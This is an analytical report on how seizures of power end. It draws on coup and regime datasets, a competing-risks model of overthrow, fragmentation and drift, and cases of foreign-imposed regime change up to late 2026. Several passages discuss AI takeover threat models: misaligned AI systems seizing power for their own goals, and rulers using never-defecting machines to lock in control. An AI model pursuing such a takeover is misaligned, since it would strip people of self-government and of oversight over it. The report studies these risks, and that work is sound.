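# Can a Seizure of Power Be Undone? Overthrow, Fragmentation and Regime Drift, under Human Rulers and under AI

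## Seizures of power and what it means to undo one

An illegitimate seizure of power means taking or keeping control of a state, or of the world, outside the rules on how such control may be gained and how far it extends. Examples include officers arresting a president, or an elected president closing parliament and ruling alone. There have been hundreds of cases in modern history, and political scientists have compiled datasets on how they began and ended. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a ruler who used AI systems instead of soldiers, police and officials might be far harder to remove, and that AI systems might one day seize power for themselves.

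"Illegitimate" here means "against the rules" and does not judge the people who broke them, so a coup against a dictator counts. In Mauritania in 2005, officers ended the Taya regime and then barred members of the military from standing in the elections that followed (Powell and Thyne, 2011, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*). That was a seizure of power too, though perhaps few people would want to reverse it.

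### The forms a seizure takes

Scholars have counted military coups more carefully than other seizures of power. Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military, or by other elites inside the state, to unseat the sitting executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this rule, the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted would require knowing their motives, which coup leaders have good reason to hide. Powell and Thyne still use the rule. After a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they recorded the event provisionally and promised to code its outcome within a week.

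The number of coups in a dataset depends a good deal on how a coup is defined. Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 candidate events from fourteen earlier datasets. They could not date 1,259 of these by matching sources, so they searched historical accounts for them. Nearly two thirds of those 1,259 did not meet their definition of a coup. Some were plots that nobody had acted on, some were guerrilla offensives or street protests, and 52 were seizures of power by leaders already in office.

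Seizures in that last group are called self-coups. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) defines a self-coup as a rapid, illegal power grab by a sitting national leader against the institutions that check him, and lists 147 cases between 1950 and 2022. Self-coups seem to have become rare in democracies. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) counts five in the 1990s, including Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992, and only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

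A slower process, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, has replaced it. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, through legal channels. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the right to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. Within six months of a 2014 law on the council that oversees judges, more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Such cases are hard to fit into any definition that rests on broken rules, because each step may be lawful. For Bermeo, the defining feature is even that every change is either put to some kind of vote or decreed by a freely elected official.

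The sensible reading, I would suggest to any reader who balks at calling this a seizure, is 

that the steps add up to one once voters, courts and legislature can no longer enforce the limits under which the government first took office. Nobody can date that moment with much confidence, and observers disagree about which countries have reached it. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw clear signs of such a path in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency, it made a claim about direction, which is weaker than a claim that a seizure is complete.

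In a conquest, the perpetrators come from outside the state. Powell and Thyne distinguish conquests from coups by who mainly carried out the overthrow. They count Iran in 1953 as a coup because Iranians overthrew Mohammad Mosaddeq, even though the CIA's influence was probably essential. They don't count Uganda in 1979 as a coup because the Tanzanian army drove out Idi Amin. Amin had himself come to power in a coup, so his fall also shows that an invasion can be a seizure of power or can undo one.

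The remaining two forms have no historical cases. In a human takeover with AI, a person or small group uses AI systems to take or keep control. In an AI takeover, the systems seize power to pursue their own goals. Tom Davidson compares the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. He considers the values and competence of whoever ends up in charge, not how easily they could be removed afterwards.

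Humans could use AI to seize power by familiar means, such as a general's coup or a president's self-coup. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people overrate drone armies and superhuman persuasion compared with the mundane advantages of holding office. Without AI, Stalin and Mao reached a position from which no other actor could realistically displace them.

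A seizure of power by a human may also be hard to separate from one by an AI. One contributor to the debate over *AI-enabled coups* points out that a person who seizes power with AI systems has to trust them and cannot easily have other people monitor them. If those systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers or operators did not intend, the would-be dictator might have made an AI takeover possible.

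### Four degrees of reversal

Undoing a seizure of power can mean any of four things: the ruler goes, the regime ends, accountable government returns, or the harm is repaired. A regime here is the set of rules, formal or informal, that decide who may rule and how. Repairing the harm is by far the most demanding of the four. Argentina went through all of them after the 1976 coup.

On 24 March 1976 the commanders of Argentina's army, navy and air force deposed President Isabel Perón, closed congress and made General Jorge Videla president. Videla handed over to another general, Roberto Viola, in March 1981, and a third, Leopoldo Galtieri, pushed Viola out before the year ended. The ruler had changed twice, but the junta still governed. The military prepared to leave power only after Argentina lost the Falklands war to Britain in June 1982. Raúl Alfonsín won a free election in October 1983,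 and when he took office on 10 December, the military regime ended and accountable government returned.

But the change of government could not bring back the people whom the security forces had abducted and who never reappeared. The new government's truth commission documented nearly 9,000 of them, and human rights organisations put the figure as high as 30,000. The captors had also taken babies from prisoners and given them to other families under false names. The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, an association of relatives, have searched for about 500 of these children and identified around 140 with the help of genetic testing. A person who learns her real name at forty recovers part of what was taken from her, but not her parents or the childhood she would have had with them. Trials and reparations also followed, with long interruptions.

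The end of the regime and the return of accountable government fell on the same day partly by luck. Bermeo followed twelve successful coups against democracies between 1990 and 2012 whose makers had promised early elections. In Haiti the promised vote never came, and the elected president returned only through an international intervention. In the other eleven cases the coup-makers held elections, after five months in Honduras and after more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. The perpetrators or their favoured candidates won half of the contests that Western observers rated acceptable. Even where opponents of the coup won, Bermeo found a substantial improvement in political and civil rights only in Lesotho. Twelve cases are few, and she wrote too early to judge the latest of them, but they are a good reason not to treat the first election after a coup as proof that anyone can now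 hold the government to account.

### Three routes, and the cases on their borders

A seizure of power can be undone in three ways, which differ in how the ruling group loses power. The ruling group is the people or AI systems whose continued cooperation decides policy and keeps the ruler in place.

- **Overthrow:** outsiders remove the ruling group. They may be foreign states or the population that the group has excluded from power.
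- **Fragmentation:** the ruling group, or the territory it holds, divides into rivals.
- **Regime drift:** the regime changes into another kind by small steps, without a break in who governs at any one moment.

Real cases don't always fit these categories neatly, so this report follows some conventions. A popular uprising counts as overthrow because the force behind it comes from outside the ruling group. One example is the 1960 South Korean protests that led President Syngman Rhee to resign. Powell and Thyne left them out of their list of coups because nobody inside the government had tried to seize power. A palace coup, in which insiders replace the ruler, counts as fragmentation, even if a foreign government encouraged the plotters. A negotiated opening, in which rulers and opposition agree on steps towards free elections, counts as drift because the incumbents keep governing under changing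 rules until they hand over power.

Counting every uprising as overthrow is the most debatable of this report's conventions. Crowds often win because soldiers refuse to shoot, and a soldier who refuses is a defecting insider. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman distinguish two kinds of rebellion. Some succeed because essential supporters of the state, such as the security forces, launch them or let them run, while others could succeed even against the consistent opposition of those supporters. The two kinds would fare very differently against a ruler whose security forces were machines, because the first kind needs someone inside the regime to hesitate.

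Argentina's case falls under more than one heading. Britain defeated the junta's forces on the islands but never tried to remove it from Buenos Aires, so this was not overthrow by a foreign state. The defeat did split the ruling group. The army dropped Galtieri and chose his successor alone, and the navy and air force then left the junta for some months. The generals governed until the handover and tried to set its terms. Under the conventions above, this last period was drift, following a fragmentation triggered by a foreign war. Such sequences are probably common, and they matter for AI because blocking one route may also block another that depended on it.

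### Reversible by whom, by when and at what cost

Calling a seizure of power "reversible" means little without specifying who would reverse it and how fully. Under Argentina's military regime, Galtieri could remove Viola in 1981, within months of Viola taking office, but voters could not remove either man. For the parents of a student whom the navy had killed in 1977, any reversal would come too late.

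A claim that a seizure of power can be undone should also specify how long that would take and how much harm it would involve. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, as Finnveden and his co-authors note. Even the most ambitious tyrannies may therefore be reversible, if one counts reversal by outside powers such as the Allies and accepts a world war with tens of millions of dead. Reversing the Haitian coup of 1991 took three years and a foreign intervention. A regime that its own population could vote out next spring belongs in a different category from either, and a yes-or-no answer would lump all three together.

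The pessimistic claim also needs care, because expectations affect behaviour. The political scientist Javier Corrales, interviewed in ECPS's *Prof. Corrales*, disputes the growing belief that democratic decline becomes almost irreversible once an elected leader starts dismantling checks and balances. He argues that even rigged elections can produce competitive outcomes. If he is right, some declines seem irreversible only because the opposition has wrongly given up.

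### Two definitions of lock-in

A seizure of power that nobody ever undoes is at the far end of the scale. Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in, but they disagree about what the word should mean. The philosopher Toby Ord worries about lost potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts a world whose civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form as an existential catastrophe. He says lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change", a definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote.

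Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this wording depends on who could make the change and what options they have, which is often hard to specify. If a dictator commands an army of loyal machines and could restore elections tomorrow but never will, change is almost impossible for his subjects, even though he could bring it about with one order. The wording is even harder to apply if the ruler is an AI system built to disfavor certain changes, because it is then unclear whether the system "could" choose them in any useful sense.

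Their own definition is based on uncertainty rather than ability. A feature of the long-term future is locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and that uncertainty has fallen sharply afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes keep a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one and treats things like the weather as random. By this definition, the dictator who could step down but won't has locked in his rule, provided the observer would have thought his rule unlikely before he seized power.

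William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), prefers this definition for much the same reason. He considers rulers who could change society but keep choosing not to among the central cases of lock-in. He also admits that there is no clear threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" fall in it, so there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and ordinary events with lasting effects. The three authors also concede that their definition treats a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions like the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and remains open to changing its mind.

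An invented example illustrates the probabilistic reading. If a regime has a constant one-in-twenty chance of ending each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the yearly chance is one in ten thousand instead, its chance of surviving the century is 99 per cent. The definition is meant to describe this second case, in which someone could still overthrow the regime in any year but is very unlikely to.

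Lock-in can also occur without the regime surviving. MacAskill imagines either the United States or China becoming the dominant world power after the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. The victor's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but which country had won might still shape everything that came later. A seizure of power could likewise settle some matter permanently before it ended, with the ruler gone and elections restored. This report follows Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman in using "lock-in" to mean an event after which a previously open feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to turn out any other way.

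Whether AI could push the yearly chance of reversal that low is disputed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman contend that AI able to do any human task as well and as cheaply as a person would make extremely stable institutions feasible. They consider the fall of past states weak evidence against this, because the causes might no longer operate. But opponents of a seizure would have AI too, and could use it to monitor the ruler and to organise. AI might also affect some routes to reversal differently from others. For example, a ruler might become safer from his own generals but remain exposed to a foreign state with better AI. Whether AI backing for a seizure makes reversal easier or harder should therefore be assessed separately for overthrow, fragmentation and regime drift.

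## How long seized power has lasted and how it has ended

The median autocratic regime since the Second World War lasted fourteen years, and when one fell, another autocracy replaced it more often than a democracy did. Both findings come from Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), which dates the start and end of all 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Their list is the closest available record of how long seized power lasts and what follows it, although it also includes monarchs whose families had held the throne for generations.

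### When a regime begins and ends

Geddes and colleagues date the start and end of a regime by changes in the rules on who can lead and who can influence policy. An autocratic regime begins when someone takes executive power by undemocratic means, when an elected government changes the rules to limit competition at later elections, or when the military bans a popular party or dictates policy in important areas. It ends when an opponent of the incumbents wins a competitive election and takes office, when a coup, uprising, civil war or invasion brings in a government with different rules, or when the ruling group rewrites the rules so that leaders can come from a different group. If the ruler leaves and none of these things happens, the regime is counted as continuing.

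Geddes and colleagues count Egypt's regime as surviving the assassination of President Anwar Sadat, because Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and kept the same arrangements. They count three regimes in Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, although serving or former military men governed the country throughout. The first was led by a general allied with civilian groups, the second by a junta of senior commanders, and the third by a colonel with personal control.

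Researchers have to judge how large a rule change must be to end a regime, and their choice considerably affects how long regimes appear to last. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, count smaller changes than Geddes and colleagues do, in a dataset that goes back to 1789. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues find 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy. Regimes therefore look roughly half as durable in the Djuve dataset. For example, Geddes and colleagues treat the Iranian monarchy as one regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues start new ones after the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

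Datasets also differ in how they date regime changes. The Loop's *Before categorising autocracies, we need to count them accurately* compares six datasets on South Korea, where protests brought down Syngman Rhee in 1960 and the army took power in 1961. Geddes and colleagues list 1960 as autocratic and 1961 as democratic. Two other datasets list 1960 as democratic and 1961 as autocratic, perhaps because one team classified each year by its first day and the others by its last.

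### How long each type lasts

Geddes and colleagues sort regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces. In a military regime, an officer corps that can restrain its own leader has this control. In a party regime the ruling party has it, in a monarchy the royal family, and in a personalist regime one man and a narrow circle around him. Idi Amin's Uganda counts as personalist, although Amin was a general, because he shut most of the army out of decisions.

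The median military or personalist regime lasted eight years. Party regimes and monarchies lasted much longer, about as long as the median unbroken stretch of autocracy, which is 23 years in one widely used dataset. About 13 per cent of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies.

A regime can fall without ending autocracy, as when a strongman ousts a junta, so the wait for accountable government is better measured by the whole unbroken period of autocracy. On the Polity index, which scores countries from fully autocratic to fully democratic, the median length of such a period is 28 years, twice the median life of a single regime.

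Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, divide party regimes further and reach a different view of them. They argue that a narrow elite keeps a regime standing when its members expect to lose everything if it falls. Aristocrats in a monarchy and officials in a communist state have that expectation, but members of an ordinary ruling party might do just as well under the next government. The study's data cover 1946 to 2009 and leave out most very small states.

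| Type of regime | Mean duration (years) | Yearly chance of falling, main estimate | Yearly chance with repression and co-optation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | 21.6 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Communist | 20.3 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Personalist | 12.5 | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Electoral autocracy | 11.1 | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| One-party, not communist | 8.4 | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Military | 8.4 | 26.7% | 4.1% |

An electoral autocracy holds multi-party elections that are not free and fair, or has a ruler whom the legislature cannot effectively restrain. Kailitz and Stockemer classify Mexico under its long-ruling party as an electoral autocracy, whereas Geddes and colleagues classify it as a party regime. Researchers who disagree about whether parties make autocracies last are therefore partly disagreeing about which regimes are party regimes.

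The yearly chances are less reliable than the durations. They describe a hypothetical country in the 1990s with typical wealth, growth and ethnic make-up. When Kailitz and Stockemer add measures of repression and of co-optation (how far the ruler has given others a place in a legislature), the yearly chance for military regimes drops from 26.7 to 4.1 per cent. The repression data begin only in the 1970s, so adding them also shrinks the sample. Monarchies and communist regimes are the safest in both versions, and that ranking is probably the most reliable part of the result.

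A regime may also be short-lived because its rulers chose to leave. Kailitz and Stockemer point out that a military government usually justifies itself by some emergency and promises to step down when the emergency ends. They argue that officers in Turkey and Honduras kept that promise. Such cases provide little evidence about how hard it would be to remove a ruler who means to stay.

Autocracies may have become more durable since these datasets ended. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright put the typical dictatorship's time in power at about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years since then, as cited by Democracy Digest. If the later figure describes regimes still in power, part of the rise could be because there are few new dictatorships to lower the average. The rise does fit Djuve and colleagues' finding that regimes of all kinds have broken down less often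 since about 1995 than between 1913 and 1995. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy, counted 92 autocracies in its 2026 report and found that the world's level of democracy was back where it stood in 1978, according to Fortune (2026).

### What replaces a fallen autocracy

Geddes and colleagues find that when an autocracy changed rulers, the regime ended only about 45 per cent of the time. Where the regime survived, it was usually because insiders had supplied the successor. Fewer than a quarter of all the changes of ruler led to democracy. The study's definition of democracy requires only a reasonably fair and competitive election in which at least a tenth of the population could vote, so the share that restored a government more fully accountable to the public must be smaller.

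The odds that democracy follows the fall of an autocracy differ by regime type. Over the whole period, only military regimes gave way to democracy more often than to a new autocracy, and personalist regimes gave way to democracy least often. The odds improved after the Cold War. Based on the record from 1990 to 2010, Geddes and colleagues would expect democracy to follow about two thirds of party regimes that fall and about half of personalist ones. Monarchies fell in eight countries after 1945, and democracy followed only in Nepal.

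How a regime ends matters even more. Geddes and colleagues call an ending coerced if it was caused by a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, and non-coerced if the incumbents lost an election or changed the rules themselves. Fewer than one in five coerced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of non-coerced ones. They warn that this comparison does not control for anything else. Rulers may negotiate precisely where democracy already had good prospects, so the comparison does not show that a country with a coerced ending would have democratised if its opposition had waited.

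Some rulers may hold on until they are forced out because they fear what will happen to them afterwards. Of the personalist leaders who lost office, 69 per cent went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37 per cent of party leaders. A personalist ruler has no party or officer corps that would outlast him and honour a promise of immunity. More than 80 per cent of personalist regimes ended by coercion.

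Of the 44 autocracies that fell between 2000 and 2017, 19 lost power through elections and ten through protests, according to *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright. Gradual change often stops before the regime itself changes. V-Dem lists 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which a country became markedly more or less democratic, and only about 32 per cent of them produced a change of regime, according to Our World in Data (2026).

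### A model with three exits

These datasets do not give separate yearly rates for overthrow, fragmentation and drift as defined here, but a simple competing-risks model shows how the three would combine. In this model, a regime ends by whichever of the three happens first. Each has a hazard rate, the chance per year that it ends a regime still standing, and the three rates add up to a total hazard H. A palace coup that changes the ruler but leaves the regime in place doesn't count as ending it.

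Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazards are 0.01 for overthrow, 0.03 for fragmentation and 0.02 for drift, so that H is 0.06. If they stay constant, the chance that the regime is still standing after t years is

exp(−Ht).

The regime's half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having ended, is then ln 2 divided by 0.06, or 11.6 years. The chance that a given route ends the regime is that route's hazard divided by H, which gives one sixth for overthrow, one half for fragmentation and one third for drift.

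To get from the end of the regime to the return of accountable government, each route needs a second number, the chance q that an exit by that route restores it. The chance of a good reversal is the sum, over the three routes, of

(hazard / H) × q.

The findings on coerced and non-coerced endings suggest rough values for q, say 0.2 each for overthrow and fragmentation and 0.75 for drift. The sum is then about 0.38. Under these assumptions, the regime is sure to fall eventually, but something other than accountable government follows in more than six cases out of ten.

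Now suppose that the ruler replaces officers and officials with machines that never defect, and that this cuts the hazards of fragmentation and drift tenfold while leaving the hazard of overthrow at 0.01. H falls to 0.015, and the half-life rises fourfold to 46 years. Overthrow's share of exits rises from one sixth to two thirds. Because overthrow seldom restores accountable government, the chance of a good reversal drops to about 0.27.

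The difference is larger if the reversal must come within fifty years. The chance of a good reversal in that time is the figure just given multiplied by the chance that the regime has ended by then. It falls from about 36 per cent before the change to about 14 per cent after it.

A regime's duration alone can be a misleading guide to the chance of a good reversal. If the ruler cuts drift tenfold but leaves fragmentation at 0.03, the half-life rises modestly, from 11.6 to 16.5 years, but the chance of a good reversal falls to about 0.23, lower than when he cut both. An observer who tracked only duration would miss that drift, the best way out, had become much rarer. The result depends on the large gap between the values of q, which might shrink if the caveat about non-coerced endings proves important.

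### Why a falling hazard matters more than a low one

If a regime has the same chance of ending every year, however small, it will eventually end with probability one. Under the same assumption, a ruler who has survived fifty years is no safer in the next year than he was in his first. Both statements can fail if the chance of ending falls as the regime ages, for example because the ruler keeps improving his surveillance or potential opponents die and nobody replaces them.

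If the total hazard starts at the same illustrative 0.06 and falls as 0.06·exp(−0.05t), it halves about every fourteen years. The hazard summed over all future time is 0.06 divided by 0.05, or 1.2, so the chance that the regime never ends is exp(−1.2), about 30 per cent. In the table, this regime starts with four times the hazard of the one with a constant hazard of 0.015, but after about 78 years it is the more likely of the two to have survived.

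| Total hazard (illustrative) | Standing after 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.06 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| Constant, 0.015 | 86% | 47% | 22% | 0.06% |
| Falling, 0.06·exp(−0.05t) | 62% | 33% | 30% | 30% |
| Falling, 0.06/(1 + 0.05t) | 61% | 22% | 12% | 2% |

The last row shows that a falling hazard is not enough by itself to let a regime last forever. The hazard there starts at 0.06 and at first declines just as fast, but the decline slows down, and the hazards of all future years add up to infinity, so the regime must end eventually. "Lock-in escape velocity", a phrase from the debate about AI, refers roughly to a hazard that falls fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

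After ten years, the two falling hazards give survival rates of 62 and 61 per cent. Researchers could not distinguish them at that age with any realistic number of historical cases, yet over five centuries a regime under one hazard is fifteen times as likely to survive as a regime under the other. Even good evidence that a ruler's position is getting safer therefore cannot establish that he will rule forever.

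The chance of lasting forever also returns to zero if a danger beyond the ruler's control, such as a foreign attack or a natural catastrophe, adds even a small constant hazard, such as 0.001 a year. A claim of permanence therefore has to account for every way the regime could end, including the unlikely ones. With that added hazard, regimes that got through the early decades would still have a half-life of nearly 700 years.

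In the exponential case, half of all the hazard the regime will ever face falls in its first fourteen years. On these assumptions, opponents who wait for a better moment to reverse the seizure would see their chances shrink.

### How far past cases can guide the estimate

Regimes appear to become less likely to fall as they age. Djuve and colleagues treat early fragility as typical and build it into their statistical model. Rulers may consolidate their position over time, or weak regimes may fall first and leave the strong ones behind, in which case individual regimes need not have become any safer.

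Suppose half of a group of a hundred regimes have a constant yearly hazard of 0.10 and the other half have a constant yearly hazard of 0.02. The average hazard starts at 0.06. After thirty years, only two or three of the high-hazard regimes remain, alongside about 27 of the low-hazard ones, and the survivors' average hazard is below 0.03. The group appears to have grown safer, although no regime's hazard has changed and all of them will eventually end. Long-lived regimes such as North Korea's are a similarly selected sample, so an observer who studies only survivors will tend to overrate how much their shared features helped them last.

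The three routes also affect one another. Exits can be counted by route whether or not the routes are independent, but the thought experiment of lowering one hazard while holding the others fixed assumes that they are. The routes share causes. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999), a review of two decades of research, found strong evidence that regime transitions of all kinds are more likely during economic downturns. Djuve and colleagues find that slow growth is linked to endings by coup and by uprising, though not to changes that incumbents guide themselves. A ruler who used AI to keep the economy growing might therefore lower several hazards at once.

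One route can also lead to another, as when defeat by Britain split Argentina's junta, and closing one can make the others more likely. Geddes and colleagues note that when a ruler refuses to negotiate or breaks an agreement, the opposition is more likely to turn to force, citing Libya and Yemen. In the model, reducing drift would then raise the hazard of overthrow, so the regime would end sooner than the arithmetic suggests, and more violently.

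Regimes also do not fall independently of one another. About a fifth of existing regimes broke down in the revolutionary year of 1848, while between 1880 and the First World War the yearly share stayed between 1 and 5 per cent. A few international upheavals account for many of the endings in the record, so it contains fewer independent cases than the totals of 280 or even 1,900 regimes suggest.

The most serious gap in this evidence is that no regime has ever ruled the whole world. Every autocracy in these datasets had foreign states around it, some of which wanted it gone. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an analysis by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to some mix of external competition, internal resistance and trouble over succession. A world government would face no pressure from other states. Other states have also kept dictators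 in power, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, and a weak world government would lack that support. But a regime strong enough to take over the world would hardly need patrons, so the absence of foreign enemies seems likely to matter more.

Estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism rest on judgement, since counts of regimes that lasted eight or twenty years can do little to settle them. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent and stresses how uncertain the figure is. The economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. The two figures cover different periods and outcomes.

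## Removal by foreign states

Governments have forced out the leaders of other states more than a hundred times since 1816. Political scientists call this foreign-imposed regime change, although in many cases the regime stayed in place after its leader was removed. On average, the target countries became little more democratic, and civil war often followed. Nuclear weapons already protect some rulers from foreign removal, and a large enough lead in AI might protect others.

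### Where an attempt can fail

To undo a seizure of power in another country, a government must have the will and the military forces to do so, remove the ruler, choose a successor and keep that successor in power.

Foreign states usually don't try to reverse a seizure of power, because governments seldom go to war over how a foreign ruler came to power. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that took Cambodia in 1975, had caused well over a million deaths by the time Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978. Even then, Vietnam acted mainly because Khmer Rouge forces kept raiding its border villages. Tanzania drove out Idi Amin after his army had invaded Tanzanian territory. Foreign states may therefore have no reason to remove a ruler who seizes power but leaves his neighbours alone.

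Self-interest can still be a strong motive. *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (Reiter 2011) reports that peace after wars between states lasted significantly longer if the victor had replaced the loser's government. But *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke) finds that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervening state and its target more often than it improves them. For example, Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila take power in Congo in 1997 and were at war with him a year later.

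Governments that want to remove a foreign leader without invading can try covert means, such as arming rebels or encouraging a coup, but Downes and O'Rourke note that these fail far more often than they succeed. Before the American raid of January 2026, they also thought threats or airstrikes were unlikely to make Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, flee. He stayed until American forces seized him in that raid.

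The intervening state usually wants a cooperative successor, who may have few supporters of his own. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), a book on two centuries of foreign-imposed regime change, Downes argues that an imposed leader has to satisfy both a foreign patron and his own population. They typically want different things, so pleasing one alienates the other. A US-backed coup brought Carlos Castillo Armas to power in Guatemala in 1954, and he was assassinated three years later.

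### How often democracy or civil war follows

Monten and Downes's *Forced to Be Free?* examined seventy foreign-imposed regime changes from the twentieth century. Because interveners may pick countries where democracy had poor prospects anyway, it compared each target with similar states that had not gone through an imposed change. Their Belfer Center summary, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that target states became little more democratic on average and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones.

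Interventions that removed a leader but left the institutions alone were the least likely to bring democracy. Sponsoring elections or building other democratic institutions helped, but only where conditions already favoured democracy: a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and earlier experience of representative government. Poor, weak states are the easiest to invade and the least likely to meet any of these conditions.

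The finding on institution-building is less settled than the main result. In *Article Review 26*, a review of the study, Peceny (2014) points out that the link between institution-building and democracy is strong across the full dataset but weakens to borderline significance when similar states are compared. He agrees that the second test deserves more weight. He objects that the data leave out cases in which outsiders changed a regime without deposing its leader, as the United States arguably did in El Salvador in the 1980s. The data also omit failed attempts, so he can't say which way a fuller list would move the result.

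Downes and Monten count any forcible or coerced removal of a leader by another government, provided the state remains formally sovereign. They include Iran in 1953, which Powell and Thyne class as a coup. Their averages therefore mix invasions with plots by insiders who had foreign help.

Reiter and Goran Peic studied civil wars since 1920 and found that imposed regime change after a war between states made a civil war eight times more likely. Civil wars are rare in any given country, so an eightfold increase can still leave the chance below one half. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes writes that about a third of imposed changes were followed by civil war within ten years. His earlier essay *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, excerpted by Bunk, gave a figure above 40 per cent.

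Reiter argues that the war leaves the state unable to function. Bombing wrecks power stations and bridges, the victor dismisses the officials who kept the water running, and people turn to insurgents when the new government cannot meet their basic needs. Downes adds that a defeated army may disintegrate, scattering thousands of armed men into the countryside.

These findings suggest that if an intervening state spares the old institutions, the old ruling group will probably keep control of them, but dismantling them may lead to civil war.

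### Cases from 1945 to 2026

| Case | Did the regime end? | Who governed next | Accountable government |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany and Japan, 1945 | Yes | Allied occupiers, then elected governments | Yes |
| Cambodia, 1979 | Yes | A communist government that Vietnam installed | No |
| Iraq, 2003 | Yes | American-led occupiers, then elected governments | Weak |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | No | Maduro's vice-president | No election date by 3 December 2026 |
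| Iran, February 2026 | Not by August 2026 | Khamenei's son, with a group of officers, clerics and civilians | No |

Germany and Japan had industrial economies, little ethnic division and some experience of elected government, and the Allies occupied them for years. These favourable conditions were not enough by themselves, since East Germany shared most of them and the Soviet Union set up a dictatorship there that lasted until 1989. Removing the German and Japanese regimes also took a world war, so these successes are weak evidence of what a smaller intervention could achieve.

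Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia stopped one of the worst mass killings of the twentieth century, but it did not bring accountable government. The Khmer Rouge fought on from the Thai border with Chinese support for more than a decade. Hun Sen, a minister in the government that Vietnam installed, became prime minister in 1985, led the country until 2023 and then handed the office to his son.

After invading Iraq, the United States dissolved the Iraqi army and dismissed members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public posts. An insurgency and a war between Sunni and Shia followed. By 2012, according to Downes and Monten, the fighting had killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, yet Freedom House, which scores countries on political freedom, rated Iraq barely more democratic than before the invasion.

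The Venezuelan operation avoided the Iraqi outcome by leaving the state intact. Maduro had claimed victory in the 2024 election without publishing the detailed tallies, and the opposition said that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026. Two days later his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as acting president at a ceremony led by her brother, the president of the National Assembly. WTOP's *Delcy Rodríguez asume formalmente como presidenta encargada* (2026) reported that the defence minister had already backed her. Donald Trump preferred to work with her and said that the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, lacked the country's support. By March, The Intercept (2026) was calling the result "regime change without a change of regime".

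When reporters asked Rodríguez in May about an election date, she answered "I don't know, someday" (Gamba, 2026, *Venezuela’s acting president deflects questions about elections*). In October an American official said that the Venezuelan government would renew the top court and then the electoral authority, after which Rodríguez would declare the presidency vacant, opening a six-month period for calling an election. Venezuela still had no election date on 3 December (The Rio Times, 2026, *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date*).

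The raid did change something, however. Machado came home in October after almost a year abroad and can move freely in the streets. She said this would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, but insisted that the repressive structure remains, with more than 400 political prisoners (The Rio Times, *Machado Says Venezuela Could Vote in July*, 2026). The United States also kept a hold over Rodríguez, which *Venezuela's Best Chance for Democracy* (Tarre, 2026) attributes to the threat of force and control of the country's oilfields. If elections do come, they will result from a negotiated opening that outsiders pushed for and that Maduro's capture only began.

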